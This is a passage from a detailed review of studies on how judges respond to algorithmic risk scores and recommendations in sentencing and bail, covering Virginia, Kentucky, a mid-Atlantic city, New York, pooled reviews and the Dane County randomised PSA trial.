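Young defendants did somewhat worse relative to older ones after 2002. Stevenson and Doleac measured how the gap between the two groups changed, and subtracted the change in the same gap among people the tool didn't cover. Young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew by about 12 percent in relative terms. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the relative increase in incarceration was 15 percentage points, so judges' own choices prevented about 11 points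 of that increase.

The finding holds in the appendix, where the actual change is 4 to 5 points across several time periods and comparison groups. The simulated change is 8 to 16 points, depending on what counts as following the recommendations.

The 15 points measure how much the gap in incarceration between young and older defendants widens. The gap can widen because fewer older people are jailed, so the figure does not mean that 15 more young people in every hundred would go to jail. In the simplest simulation in the appendix, everyone with a tick avoids custody and everyone else's sentence stays the same. Incarceration then falls by 19 points overall, while the age gap widens by 12. About 27 percent of eligible defendants were young, so incarceration falls by roughly 10 points for the young and 22 for everyone else. The working paper's 15-point simulation also removes any leniency that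 judges showed to young people without a tick, although no recommendation required this.

Judges therefore kept the age gap small partly by being lenient towards young defendants and partly by refusing alternatives to many older ones who had a tick.

There is good evidence that judges were more lenient with younger defendants. In the working paper, defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get an alternative to incarceration than older defendants with the same score and the same recommended sentence, whether or not they had a tick. In the appendix, their sentences were about 23 percent shorter.

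Stevenson and Doleac tested whether the difference in sentences arose because judges could tell which young defendants were unlikely to reoffend. They built a second risk score from much more of the court record and accounted for it as well. The difference barely changed, so better use of the recorded facts doesn't explain it. Judges may still have learned something useful in the courtroom that isn't in the records, such as whether a defendant had a supportive family.

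Differences in criminal record are another possible explanation, and one that is harder to dismiss. Because youth adds so many points, a 20-year-old with the same score as a 45-year-old will usually have a much shorter record. A judge who ignored age and considered only the record would give the 20-year-old a lighter sentence. Taking account of the recommended sentence, which also reflects the record, removes some but perhaps not all of this problem. Mercy is still the most natural explanation given how courts usually treat the young, but the 23 percent may overstate it.

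### Race

Virginia's tools do not use race as an input, but they use several facts that are linked to it. White defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a low-risk score than black defendants with the same recommended sentence. Earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status contributed most to the difference in scores.

Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable statewide change in the gap between black and white defendants' sentences after Virginia introduced the tool. In their working paper, they could not rule out a relative increase of up to 12 percent in the length of black defendants' sentences. In the appendix, the estimates for sentence length range from a 3 percent fall to a 6 percent rise, and none is clearly different from zero. The estimates for incarceration are all slightly below zero, which if anything would favour black defendants.

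Scores were less favourable to black defendants, but the racial gap in sentencing did not change. The effect of a tool depends on what judges did before they had it, and these judges were already giving black defendants harsher sentences.

Virginia judges still gave black defendants longer sentences than white defendants when they had the risk scores in front of them. In the appendix to their paper, Stevenson and Doleac report that black defendants' sentences were about 15 percent longer than those of white defendants with the same score and recommended sentence. The difference remained about 12 percent after they accounted for which judge heard the case and for a second risk score that included race as a predictor, so differences in recorded risk don't explain it. Unrecorded differences, such as the quality of the defence lawyer or the deal a prosecutor offered, might explain some of it.

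The finding about the most responsive courts is less certain. In the working paper, Stevenson and Doleac estimated the jump at the cut-off for each judge and singled out those above the median. Among these judges, the chance of incarceration rose by about 4 percentage points for black defendants relative to white ones after the tool arrived, and relative sentence length rose by about 17 percent. Black defendants had higher scores to begin with, and these judges were also more lenient toward white defendants with high scores.

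If this is right, greater reliance on the tool widened the racial gap. But a judge with few borderline cases can show a large jump by chance, so the selection of judges is noisy. The 4-point rise in incarceration is only weakly significant. Stevenson and Doleac acknowledge that judges who respond to scores may differ from their colleagues in other ways. They call the result a red flag and decline to generalise from it. The published appendix has no table for these courts, and the 2024 abstract doesn't mention race. The result therefore needs checking elsewhere before anyone relies heavily on it.

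It is also unclear how the racial gap in incarceration would have changed if judges had always followed the tool. The gap grew by 3.7 points in the working paper's main simulation. In the appendix simulations, the change ranges from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 3, depending largely on whether low-risk people facing prison go free or serve a short jail term.

### Why reoffending did not fall

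Moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people should prevent some crime, even if the total stays the same. Stevenson and Doleac cite Kleinberg and colleagues' (2018) simulation of bail decisions, in which an algorithm cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people, but there was no comparable drop in Virginia.

Their preferred explanation is that judges had aims other than preventing crime. Leniency towards the young is the main example. Among defendants with the same score and recommended sentence, women also got sentences about 12 percent shorter than men did, and unemployed defendants got sentences about 7 percent shorter than others did. Judges may have worried about separating mothers from children, or felt sympathy for someone who sold drugs because they were poor. The published abstract calls the pattern only "suggestive of alternative objectives". If this explanation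 is right, earlier studies that counted every release of a high-risk person as a mistake probably exaggerated how badly judges predict.

Another possibility is that the tool predicts poorly. A common measure of a tool's accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend. A coin toss would give 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. Virginia's tool gets 0.579. The second score, which Stevenson and Doleac built with machine learning and many more facts, gets only 0.591. This suggests that the available records allowed only weak prediction, and that the state's simple checklist did about as well as they allowed. Prediction is hard partly because the tool covers people with similar, fairly minor offences, who are difficult to tell apart.

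The scores had some predictive value. In the working paper, among defendants who avoided custody, the reconviction rate was about 14 percentage points higher in the top tenth of scores than in the bottom tenth. The Commission's later tools appear to distinguish better between higher-risk and lower-risk people. *Assessing Risk* reports reconviction rates of 12 percent for low-risk drug offenders and 44 percent for higher-risk ones. Stevenson and Doleac could not tell how much of this kind of information judges already had from reading the file.

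The small size of the response matters at least as much as either explanation. Sentences changed by 7 to 10 percent at the two ends of the risk scale, or about a month on an average sentence of 10 or 11 months. A 14-point difference in reconviction over three years comes to about 0.4 points a month, so moving one month of custody from a person in the lowest-risk tenth to a person in the highest-risk tenth would prevent about 0.4 convictions for every hundred such pairs. This estimate is rough, but the study can't detect an effect much smaller than one point. Even if judges had shown young defendants no leniency, a change this small would have been very hard to see in the reconviction rate.

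Stevenson and Doleac also considered whether custody made high-risk people more likely to reoffend, which would cancel out the crime it prevented. In the working paper, defendants just above the cut-off, who served more time, were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years and 6 points less likely within seven. This counts against the idea, but the 8-point drop looks too large to result from a 6-point rise in incarceration and somewhat longer sentences. The effect was also not statistically significant when they counted new convictions instead of charges.

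### Shorter sentences for rape

For sex offences, the working paper found that people just above the first cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and their sentences were about 34 percent longer. Judges evidently noticed the raised ceiling. Yet the tool made sentences for rape more lenient overall, even though it could only make the guidelines harsher. After it was introduced, the incarceration rate for people convicted of rape fell by 5 percentage points, and their sentences became about 24 percent shorter.

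In a later article on this tool, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) found that sentences for sexual assault instead became longer. The reform had also raised the lower end of the guidelines for sexual assault but not for rape, so leniency was harder to justify.

For rape, they suggest that the tool gave judges political cover. A judge who is lenient with a sex offender risks a public outcry if the person offends again, but can point to a low score as a second opinion. Several judges gave this explanation in interviews, and bail judges have described using scores in a similar way. But the sentencing records provide no direct test of this explanation.

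The main alternative explanation is that judges learned from the tool that sex offenders were less dangerous than they had thought. Stevenson and Doleac doubt this because the form gives no probability of reoffending. But if the three boxes were empty for most defendants, as they are now for about two-thirds of those sentenced for rape, judges could have concluded even without a probability that most were not high risk. Both cover and information may have influenced them. The number of cases is also small, since sex offences made up only about 3 percent of the felony cases in the study.

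### Prosecutors, plea deals and missing scores

Prosecutors and defence lawyers helped shape some of these decisions through plea agreements. About 90 percent of felony cases in the year to June 2025 ended in guilty pleas, which were just as common when Stevenson and Doleac's data begin. A plea agreement can fix the exact sentence, and a judge who rejects it must hand the case to another judge. Both sides can see the risk result while they negotiate, so that result may change what the prosecutor offers before the judge sees the case. Accepting a plea agreement is among the most common reasons Virginia judges give for sentencing above or below the guidelines.

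The 6-point jump at the cut-off therefore reflects the decisions of lawyers as well as judges. Judges still influence the plea deals, because lawyers try to predict what a judge will accept. We can't tell from the records how much of the jump is due to each group. This matters because a written warning addressed to judges would do little about a score that had already shaped the prosecutor's offer.

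About 30 percent of the defendants who seemed eligible for the nonviolent tool never got a score. A few were actually ineligible because they had a mandatory minimum sentence or a large quantity of cocaine, which the records for the earlier years don't always show. These exclusions account for only about 3 percent of cases. Commission staff told Stevenson and Doleac that the form was less likely to be completed when a plea agreement already fixed the sentence. The completion rate later rose to 88 percent of eligible cases in the 2016 fiscal year.

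The missing scores affect the two methods differently. The before-and-after comparisons include everyone who seemed eligible, even people who were never scored, which dilutes the estimates. If the tool had no effect on unscored defendants, the 4-point relative rise for young people would be nearly 6 points among those with a score. The cut-off comparison includes only people with completed forms. Staff tended to skip the form when the sentence was already settled, so the scores in this comparison were more likely to affect the sentence. The effect across all eligible defendants was probably smaller.

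## How bail judges respond to scores and recommendations

Virginia's ticked box combined a prediction with advice, so researchers can't separate their effects using the sentencing records. They can come closer with Kentucky's bail records, because judges there could hear defendants' risk levels for years before the state attached recommendations to them.

### Kentucky's 2011 bail law

Kentucky judges usually set bail by phone. Within 24 hours of a booking, a pretrial officer calls the judge, describes the defendant and the alleged offence, and gets a decision within a few minutes. The defendant isn't on the call, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charge. The judge's main choice is whether to require money for release.

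The officer also works out a risk score. From March 2011 to June 2013 the score came from a 12-question checklist worth up to 24 points. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a past misdemeanour conviction added 2. Officers classed 0 to 5 points as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high, and gave judges only the level.

House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011, after the state's incarcerated population had grown sharply over the previous decade. The law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, and made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

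The law's recommendation differed greatly from what judges had been doing. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, reports that 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been releasing only 32 percent without money bail. Lawmakers applied the recommendation to scores below 14, though a cutoff of 4 would have matched existing practice.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor who co-wrote the Virginia study, published an evaluation of the law in 2018. According to The Intercept (2020), she found that the share of defendants released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, with a larger rise for those at low or moderate risk. More than half of the increase had disappeared by the start of 2016, as judges, she said, "were going back to their prior ways."

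Judges' response to Virginia's tool had faded too. *ACS Releases Roadblock to Reform* (2018), the American Constitution Society's announcement of a report by Stevenson and Doleac on both states, points to the way judges get and keep their jobs, which rewards them for looking tough on crime. That may explain why judges resisted the advice, but not why their response faded over time, since Kentucky's judges faced the same pressure in 2011. Kentucky also replaced its checklist with the PSA in July 2013, so the later figures partly reflect a different tool.

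Advice to judges also seems to have much less effect than a rule that bypasses them. Albright (2025) studied Administrative Release, a programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences. Among eligible defendants, release without money or unsecured bail more than tripled, rising by 50 percentage points. These defendants faced minor charges, so the comparison with Kentucky's 13 points is only rough.

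### Separating the prediction from the recommendation

Albright used the 2011 law to test whether a recommendation affects judges' decisions beyond the effect of the risk score behind it. The formula for the score and the cut-offs between risk levels stayed the same throughout the study period. The data cover more than 130,000 first bail decisions between March 2011 and June 2013. Albright excluded offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests, because the mix of those cases could have changed when the bail recommendations did.

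The first comparison uses difference-in-differences, the before-and-after method that Stevenson and Doleac used in Virginia. Only defendants at low or moderate risk got the new recommendation. Their rate of release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points relative to that of high-risk defendants, from a starting rate of 31 percent. The rise appeared at every score from 0 to 13.

Some of the 15 points could come from judges hearing the risk level for the first time, rather than from the recommendation. Before the law, officers could mention the level on the call but didn't have to. After it, they had to.

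To isolate the effect of the recommendation, Albright compared defendants on either side of the two cut-offs. A defendant with 13 points and one with 14 are nearly the same risk, but after the law the first was labelled "moderate" and recommended for release, while the second was labelled "high" and had no such recommendation. The gap in their outcomes combines the effects of the label and the recommendation with a difference in criminal record, since people with 14 points were more likely to have a felony conviction. The label and the difference in records also existed before the law, so subtracting the old gap from the new one should leave the effect of the recommendation. The cut-off between 5 and 6 points serves as a check, because the label changes there but the recommendation doesn't.

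| Cut-off | What changes there after the law | Gap in release without money bail, before | Gap after | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate (5 to 6 points) | Label only | 7.9 points | 9.9 points | 2.0 points |
| Moderate to high (13 to 14 points) | Label and recommendation | 6.5 points | 12.7 points | 6.2 points |

If every judge had already been hearing the levels before the law, the gap in the first row should have been the same in both periods. It was 80 percent as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges were hearing the level in about 80 percent of cases. The 6.2 percentage points may therefore include up to a fifth of the label's effect at the higher cut-off. That effect is at most about 8.1 percentage points (6.5 divided by 0.8), and a fifth of it is 1.6. The recommendation then accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points. Only 16 percent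 of defendants with a score of 14 were released without money bail, so this is a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent.

The data from before the law are the weak part of this calculation. Kentucky had revised its checklist in March 2011, which left less than three months of usable data, and few defendants scored near the higher cut-off, so the gap of 6.5 points is noisy. The range of 4.6 to 6.2 was also calculated as if the 80 percent were exact, so the true range must be wider.

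Albright also ran a test that doesn't depend on the cut-offs. It looked at people charged with a misdemeanour who had a score of zero, meaning no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. They made up 7 percent of cases. A judge can tell within seconds that such a person is low risk, so hearing the words "low risk" should not change the decision. Before the law, 66 percent of them were released without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 14 to 15 percentage points relative to high-risk defendants. This is probably the most persuasive result in the study, though high-risk defendants are an odd comparison group for people with no record.

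Earlier research that Albright cites found a similar effect in sentencing. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) studied cases in which someone had miscalculated the sentence that the guidelines recommended, and found that the mistaken recommendations, whether too high or too low, still changed sentences.

### Beliefs, or the cost of a visible mistake

Why would advice move a judge who already knows the risk level? Albright sets out two models. In both of them, a judge compares the expected cost of two choices and releases the defendant without money bail if:

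chance of misconduct × cost to the judge of that misconduct < chance that money bail leads to jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Misconduct here means a new arrest or a missed court date. Releasing someone who then offends damages the judge's reputation because it looks like a mistake, while nobody can show that a jailed defendant would have behaved.

In a hypothetical case, a judge thinks the chance of misconduct is 20 percent and that money bail would keep the defendant in jail half the time. The judge rates the harm of a release that goes wrong at 10 and the harm of a jailing at 3. The expected harm is 2 for release and 1.5 for money bail, so the judge sets money bail.

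In the first model, a recommendation can only change the judge's estimate of the chance of misconduct. Kentucky's recommendation followed automatically from the risk level, which the judge already had, so it added no information. The estimate stays at 20 percent and the decision doesn't change. In the second model, the recommendation lowers the judge's penalty for a mistake, because a judge who followed the legislature's advice can share the blame with the legislature. If the penalty falls from 10 to 7, the expected penalty for release is 1.4, and the judge releases the defendant even though the estimated chance of misconduct is still 20 percent.

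The first model predicts no change after June 2011. The second predicts more release without money bail for people at low and moderate risk and no change for people at high risk, which is what happened. The second model also fits what Esthappan's bail judges and some Virginia judges said about using scores as cover.

The data count more clearly against the first model, in which recommendations change judges' beliefs, than for the second, in which they change the blame judges expect. A risk level ranks people but gives no probability, so a judge who had assumed that "moderate" meant dangerous could have changed that belief because of the law. This is less plausible for people with a score of zero, although judges had been setting money bail for a third of them. The law also made overriding slightly more trouble, since the judge had to give a reason, and some judges may have accepted that the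 legislature was entitled to set the policy. A summary of the study by Albright for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis describes the results as consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions", which is broad enough to cover trouble as well as blame.

Blame doesn't easily explain the later fade, because the recommendation was still law in 2016 and should still have protected judges from criticism. Perhaps judges learned that the public blamed them anyway. Albright's data end in mid-2013, too early to settle the question.

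Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges up for re-election in competitive partisan races became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Defendants' rates of misconduct barely changed. The timing suggests that judges were thinking about public reaction, including blame, but a judge who just got tougher before an election would also follow more recommendations to detain.

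If blame does matter, a written warning could reduce judges' reliance on a score even without changing their estimate of risk or their confidence in it. A judge who releases someone because of a low score is less protected from blame if the same document warns that the score may be unreliable. The warning could also give some protection to a judge who rejects a high score.

### How good the overrides are

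Kentucky's results show that recommendations change decisions, but leave open whether judges are right to override them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examined overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020.

The city's tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. It recommends detention for defendants who score 6 for new arrest (16 percent of cases) and some form of release for everyone else. Judges rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. They still responded to the tool, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points between new-arrest scores of 5 and 6. As in Kentucky, that drop combines the effects of a worse score and a different recommendation.

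A judge may override a tool's recommendation because they disagree with it about who is risky, or because they agree about risk but want to release more people. This makes overrides hard to evaluate. Angelova and colleagues wanted to study disagreements about risk, so they compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate.

Suppose a judge sees 100 defendants and releases 80, of whom 16 miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20 percent. Now suppose the tool had chosen the 80 defendants with the lowest scores, and 14 of them would have missed court or been arrested again, a rate of 17.5 percent. The judge released the same number of people but chose them less well. A judge who was more lenient than the city's policy, but still released the defendants with the lowest scores, would have the same misconduct rate as the tool.

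The 17.5 percent is hard to estimate because the judge jailed some of those 80 low-scoring people, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. But the city assigns judges by shift, so defendants arrested at the same time and place get a judge more or less by chance. Some judges release almost everyone below a given score. For each judge, the researchers plotted the misconduct rate of defendants in that group against the share of the group released, then extended the line to the point where everyone in the group would be released. Repeating this at many scores gave them a benchmark for every judge's release rate.

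*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool, a figure the journal version keeps. The other 10 percent beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness. Overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15 percent. Nearly 70 percent of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use them to identify its best judges.

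The better judges did not override more often, or for defendants who looked different on paper. They had similar politics and experience to their colleagues, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. What set them apart was how they used facts that the tool leaves out:

| | Judges who beat the tool | Judges who did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Facts outside the score | Responded to aggravating factors noted by the pretrial officer | Gave too much weight to weak signs of risk, such as an out-of-state address |
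| Conditions of release | More likely to order drug treatment or mental health counselling | More likely to set money bail |
| After a defendant in another case was arrested for serious violence | Reacted less | Jailed more low-risk people, with no detectable gain in safety |
| What they said mattered, in a survey about money bail | Mental health, drug use and ability to pay | Demographic factors such as race |

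The researchers also trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the tool. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so whatever else they considered must have helped. The other judges did worse than their model, which means they would have made better decisions by applying their own usual habits mechanically.

These comparisons assume that judges aim only to prevent missed court dates and new arrests. That is reasonable here because local law allows bail judges no other aim, whereas judges sentencing in Virginia may have others. Bail judges might still care more about one of these outcomes than the other, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates or only new arrests. However, conditions in this court were poor for human judgement. Judges usually decided from the written report before the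 hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and prosecutors almost never attended. Judges who hear more about a defendant might have more to add.

The study compares judges who have the tool with the tool alone, so it doesn't show how well the same judges would decide without it. Still, in a court like this one, a warning that led judges to override the tool's recommendations more often would probably increase misconduct, unless it also helped them choose which ones to reject.

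### Race and uneven adherence

Studies disagree about whether following recommendations widens or narrows racial gaps. In an earlier draft of the Kentucky study, Albright (2024) found that the 2011 recommendation increased release without money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, white and Black defendants with low or moderate scores were released at nearly the same rate. Afterwards, the rate for white defendants was about 10 points higher, even among people with identical scores.

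Most of the racial difference came from differences between judges, rather than from individual judges treating the two groups differently. When Albright let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by three-quarters and was no longer statistically significant. The judges who responded least tended to work in places with more Black defendants. For every 10-point increase in the Black share of a judge's caseload, the judge's response was about 4 points smaller. In a 2018 evaluation, Stevenson had found the same pattern in release from jail.

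Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study from the research institute RAND. They compared judges by how often each followed recommendations to release. Fifteen percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent more than 70 percent of the time. Racial gaps in detention were smaller among the judges who followed them more often.

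Both findings can be true, as an invented example shows. Imagine that two counties release 30 percent of all defendants, Black and white. The state then recommends more release. The judge in County A responds, the judge in County B does not, and neither treats Black and white defendants differently:

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Share released after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| County A | 900 | 100 | 50% of each group |
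| County B | 100 | 100 | 30% of each group |
| Share released statewide | 48% | 40% | |

The recommendation created an 8-point gap between Black and white defendants because half of the Black defendants, but only a tenth of the white defendants, live in County B, where the judge ignored it. If that judge followed it too, the gap would close. Albright measured what happened when a state introduced a recommendation and judges took it up unevenly, while the RAND study compared outcomes between judges who follow a recommendation often and those who follow it rarely.

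The RAND comparison also has a weakness. Judges who often followed the recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as those who rarely did, and a judge who detains very few people has little room for a large racial gap. Frequent followers may also differ from their colleagues in other ways. The judge's area, age and previous job all helped predict adherence, and half of the variation remained unexplained. Anwar and colleagues conclude that more adherence would increase releases and narrow racial gaps without harming public safety. They found that defendants reoffended at the same rate under both kinds of judge, but this doesn't show that a reluctant judge who started following the recommendations would get the same results as a willing one.

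Following a tool's recommendations can narrow a racial gap only if the tool treats Black and white defendants more evenly than judges do. If Kentucky judges had always followed the recommendation, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to get release without money bail, because Black defendants had higher scores on average. The actual gap after the law was 9.3 points. In Virginia, where the tool recommended alternatives much less often for Black defendants, the judges who responded to it most may have widened the gap.

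Albright's 2025 version omits the race analysis and uses race only as a control variable. It also lowers the headline effect for borderline cases from 50 percent to 30–40 percent. The race result may still be right, since the paper's narrower focus could explain the omission and Stevenson had found much the same thing. But Albright and Stevenson both relied on records from one state and one reform, so the race result deserves less confidence than the main result.

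### What New York's agreement rates leave out

The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* reports how often judges agreed with the city's tool in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool estimates how likely people are to return to court. It recommended release on recognizance (release on a promise to return) in 88 percent of cases.

| Charge | Tool recommended release on recognizance | Judges followed that recommendation |
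|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 83% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 51% |
| Violent felony | 79% | 30% |

These figures don't show that judges rely on the tool for misdemeanours and ignore it for violent felonies. Judges would release most people charged with misdemeanours whatever the tool recommended, and state law rules out bail for many of them, so the 83 percent may reflect very little reliance on the tool. Without the tool, the 30 percent for violent felonies might have been 15 percent, which would make its influence considerable, or it might still have been 30 percent.

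A judge who already weighs age and criminal record in a regular way will often agree with a checklist built from the same facts, even without seeing it, so agreement alone doesn't show that the checklist influenced the decision. A Houston study offers limited evidence that many magistrates decide in a regular way. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce the decisions of 21 bail magistrates with small decision trees, which are short sequences of yes-or-no questions about matters such as age, pending cases and earlier bail revocations. They first set aside the cases that no good tree could explain, which made up 2 to 33 percent of decisions, depending on the magistrate. For 17 of the 21, a simple tree correctly predicted at least 85 percent of the remaining decisions. However, magistrates refused a personal bond (release without paying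 money) in 82.5 percent of all the cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have done nearly as well.

In New York, the tool recommended release on recognizance at almost identical rates for Black, Hispanic and white defendants charged with violent felonies, but judges followed that recommendation for 26 percent of Black defendants, 32 percent of Hispanic defendants and 43 percent of white defendants. The Data Collaborative for Justice links the difference to judges giving too much weight to facts the tool has already counted, such as past convictions and unstable housing. Anwar and colleagues similarly found that judges who departed from recommendations penalised criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more heavily than the tool did. The New York gap may have existed before the tool, though, and the tool could even have reduced it.

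### What the pooled studies find

Two systematic reviews have tried to combine the observational research, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise both. Viljoen and colleagues (2019) pooled 22 studies and found that risk tools were associated with less incarceration and slightly less reoffending. The odds ratio for incarceration was 0.63, so if 50 percent of defendants were incarcerated without a tool, about 39 percent would be with one. The odds ratio for reoffending was 0.85, so a rate of 30 percent without a tool would correspond to about 27 percent with one.

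A fall of 11 points in incarceration would be large, though Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call these reductions small, and it would be much better than anything Virginia achieved. But Viljoen and colleagues judged that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and rated the overall strength of the evidence as low. Kentucky shows one way such bias can arise. The law that introduced the bail recommendation there also required police to stop arresting people for many minor offences, so a study that only compared the number of people in jail before and after would have attributed the effect of the policing change to judges and their risk tool. Randomly assigning cases avoids this problem, but very few courts have allowed it.

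Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles to see how risk tools affect racial and ethnic disparities. They found little evidence that the tools made disparities worse, but cautioned that good studies were scarce. An average across courts may not be very informative. If recommendations widen disparities where judges follow them unevenly and narrow them where most judges follow them, the two effects could cancel out in a pooled estimate.

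## Randomised trials of a bail risk score in Wisconsin and Utah

A few courts have allowed randomised trials, which can measure reliance directly. Staff work out the score and recommendation in every case, but judges see them only in a randomly chosen subset of cases. Researchers can then compare how often judges' decisions match the recommendation with and without seeing it. If they match 70 percent of the time when judges don't see it and 76 percent when they do, the 6-point difference is due to reliance.

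Random assignment also separates the tool's effect from the effects of other changes a court makes at the same time. Dane County, Wisconsin, began using the PSA in April 2017 as part of a larger set of reforms. A rule from the year before had cut the average wait in jail for a first hearing from more than 65 hours to about 48, and the county was starting to send text message reminders of court dates. Greiner, Halen and colleagues point out in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (2020) that such changes make it hard to judge the PSA by comparing the county before and after its adoption.

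### Even and odd case numbers

The Access to Justice Lab at Harvard Law School ran the Dane County trial from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, with funding from Arnold Ventures, the philanthropy behind the PSA. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. In even-numbered cases, staff gave a PSA printout to the commissioner (the judicial officer who decides bail there), the prosecutor and the defence lawyer. In odd-numbered cases, the software would not print one. The two groups were very similar. In the first year's 2,262 cases, about 70 percent of each group faced a felony charge, and the median age in both was 31.

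The commissioner's main choice was between a signature bond, which releases the defendant without payment, and cash bail. Wisconsin has no bail bond companies, so a defendant on cash bail must pay the full amount to be released. Hearings lasted three to seven minutes, with a lawyer on each side. The *Loomis* warning covers COMPAS scores in presentence reports, so it did not apply to these hearings.

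One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases. He told the researchers that he looked first at the missed-court score and the facts behind it, then checked for a pending case, which the prosecutor didn't always know about. He gave less weight to the county's recommendation because he doubted it was based on evidence. The trial tests the whole printout, including the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history. Some of the printout's effect could come from a fact, such as a pending case, that Hanson would otherwise have missed.

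### How the commissioner's decisions changed

Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, a summary of the final results, found that the printout moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. They give the example of defendants with a new-crime score of 5 out of 6:

| Decision at a new-crime score of 5 | Without printout | With printout |
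|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 58% | 45% |
| Cash bail of $500 or less | 19% | 30% |
| Higher cash bail | 23% | 25% |

Nearly all of the extra cash bail was for small sums. Wisconsin law limits bail to the amount needed to get the defendant back to court, so the new-crime score shouldn't have raised it. But this score shares several inputs with the missed-court score, and Hanson may have been responding to that one.

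The shift was much harder to see across all cases. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first arrests of 1,891 people from the first year. The commissioner ordered 705 signature bonds in the 943 cases without a printout and 705 in the 948 cases with one. The researchers concluded that the PSA had little overall effect on his decisions.

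They also found hints that the printout made him more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men. From their counts, 79 percent of women got a signature bond without the printout and 84 percent with it, while the share for men was 74 percent without it and 72 percent with it. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The printout had no clear effect on racial differences in his decisions. The share who got a signature bond was 73 percent without the printout and 74 percent with it for non-white defendants, and 77 and 75 percent for white defendants.

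The totals were identical because the printout led to more signature bonds for some people and more cash bail for others, and the two changes cancelled out. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the same decisions with the tool's recommendations, including those the commissioner never saw. Where the tool recommended a signature bond, he ordered one in 85 percent of cases without the printout and 89 percent with it. Where it recommended cash bail, he ordered it in 43 percent of cases without the printout and 52 percent with it. Overall agreement rose from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, an increase of 5.6 points with a 95 percent range of roughly 2 to 10.

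In the interim results, the type and amount of bail also varied less from case to case when the commissioner had the printout. Greiner and colleagues describe this effect as strong and the shift towards the recommendations as mild.

### No change in rearrests or missed hearings

In the December 2019 interview, the researchers asked Hanson what he would say if the printout had no effect on missed court dates, new crimes or time in jail. He replied, "I'd be astonished." In the final results, new arrests followed in 28 percent of cases with the printout and 27 percent without it. Griffin and colleagues found no significant difference in these rates, or in violent arrests, missed hearings, days in jail before the case ended, or several measures of racial fairness.

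They offer two tentative explanations. One is that the PSA sorted people poorly by risk in Dane County. Among defendants who spent at least a day out of jail before their case ended, those who scored high for risk of missing court missed it only modestly more often than those who scored low. This comparison may understate the tool's accuracy, since people with high scores probably spent longer in jail and had less time to miss a hearing.

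The other explanation is that bail made little difference to behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on, say, low cash bail, which leaves very little for a risk score to improve. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, the printout moved about 13 in every 100 from a signature bond to cash bail. If cash bail deterred 5 percent of those 13, it would prevent misconduct by fewer than one person in 100. The trial could not have detected so small a difference, so the unchanged outcomes don't show whether the commissioner used the score well.

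### Whether the decisions were better

Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to test the quality of the decisions more directly. They counted two kinds of error: a judge could give a signature bond to someone who then misbehaved, or set cash bail for someone who would have behaved on a signature bond. The second kind cannot be observed in any single case, because the defendant was not given a signature bond.

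Randomisation avoids this problem. The two groups are alike, so the same share of each would have behaved on a signature bond. If more of those people got signature bonds in one group, fewer got needless cash bail. In the first-year counts for new arrests, 52.4 percent of cases without the printout ended in a signature bond and no arrest, compared with 53.1 percent of cases with it. Needless cash bail therefore fell by about 0.7 points. Signature bonds followed by an arrest fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent, and the two types of error together fell by about 1.7 points.

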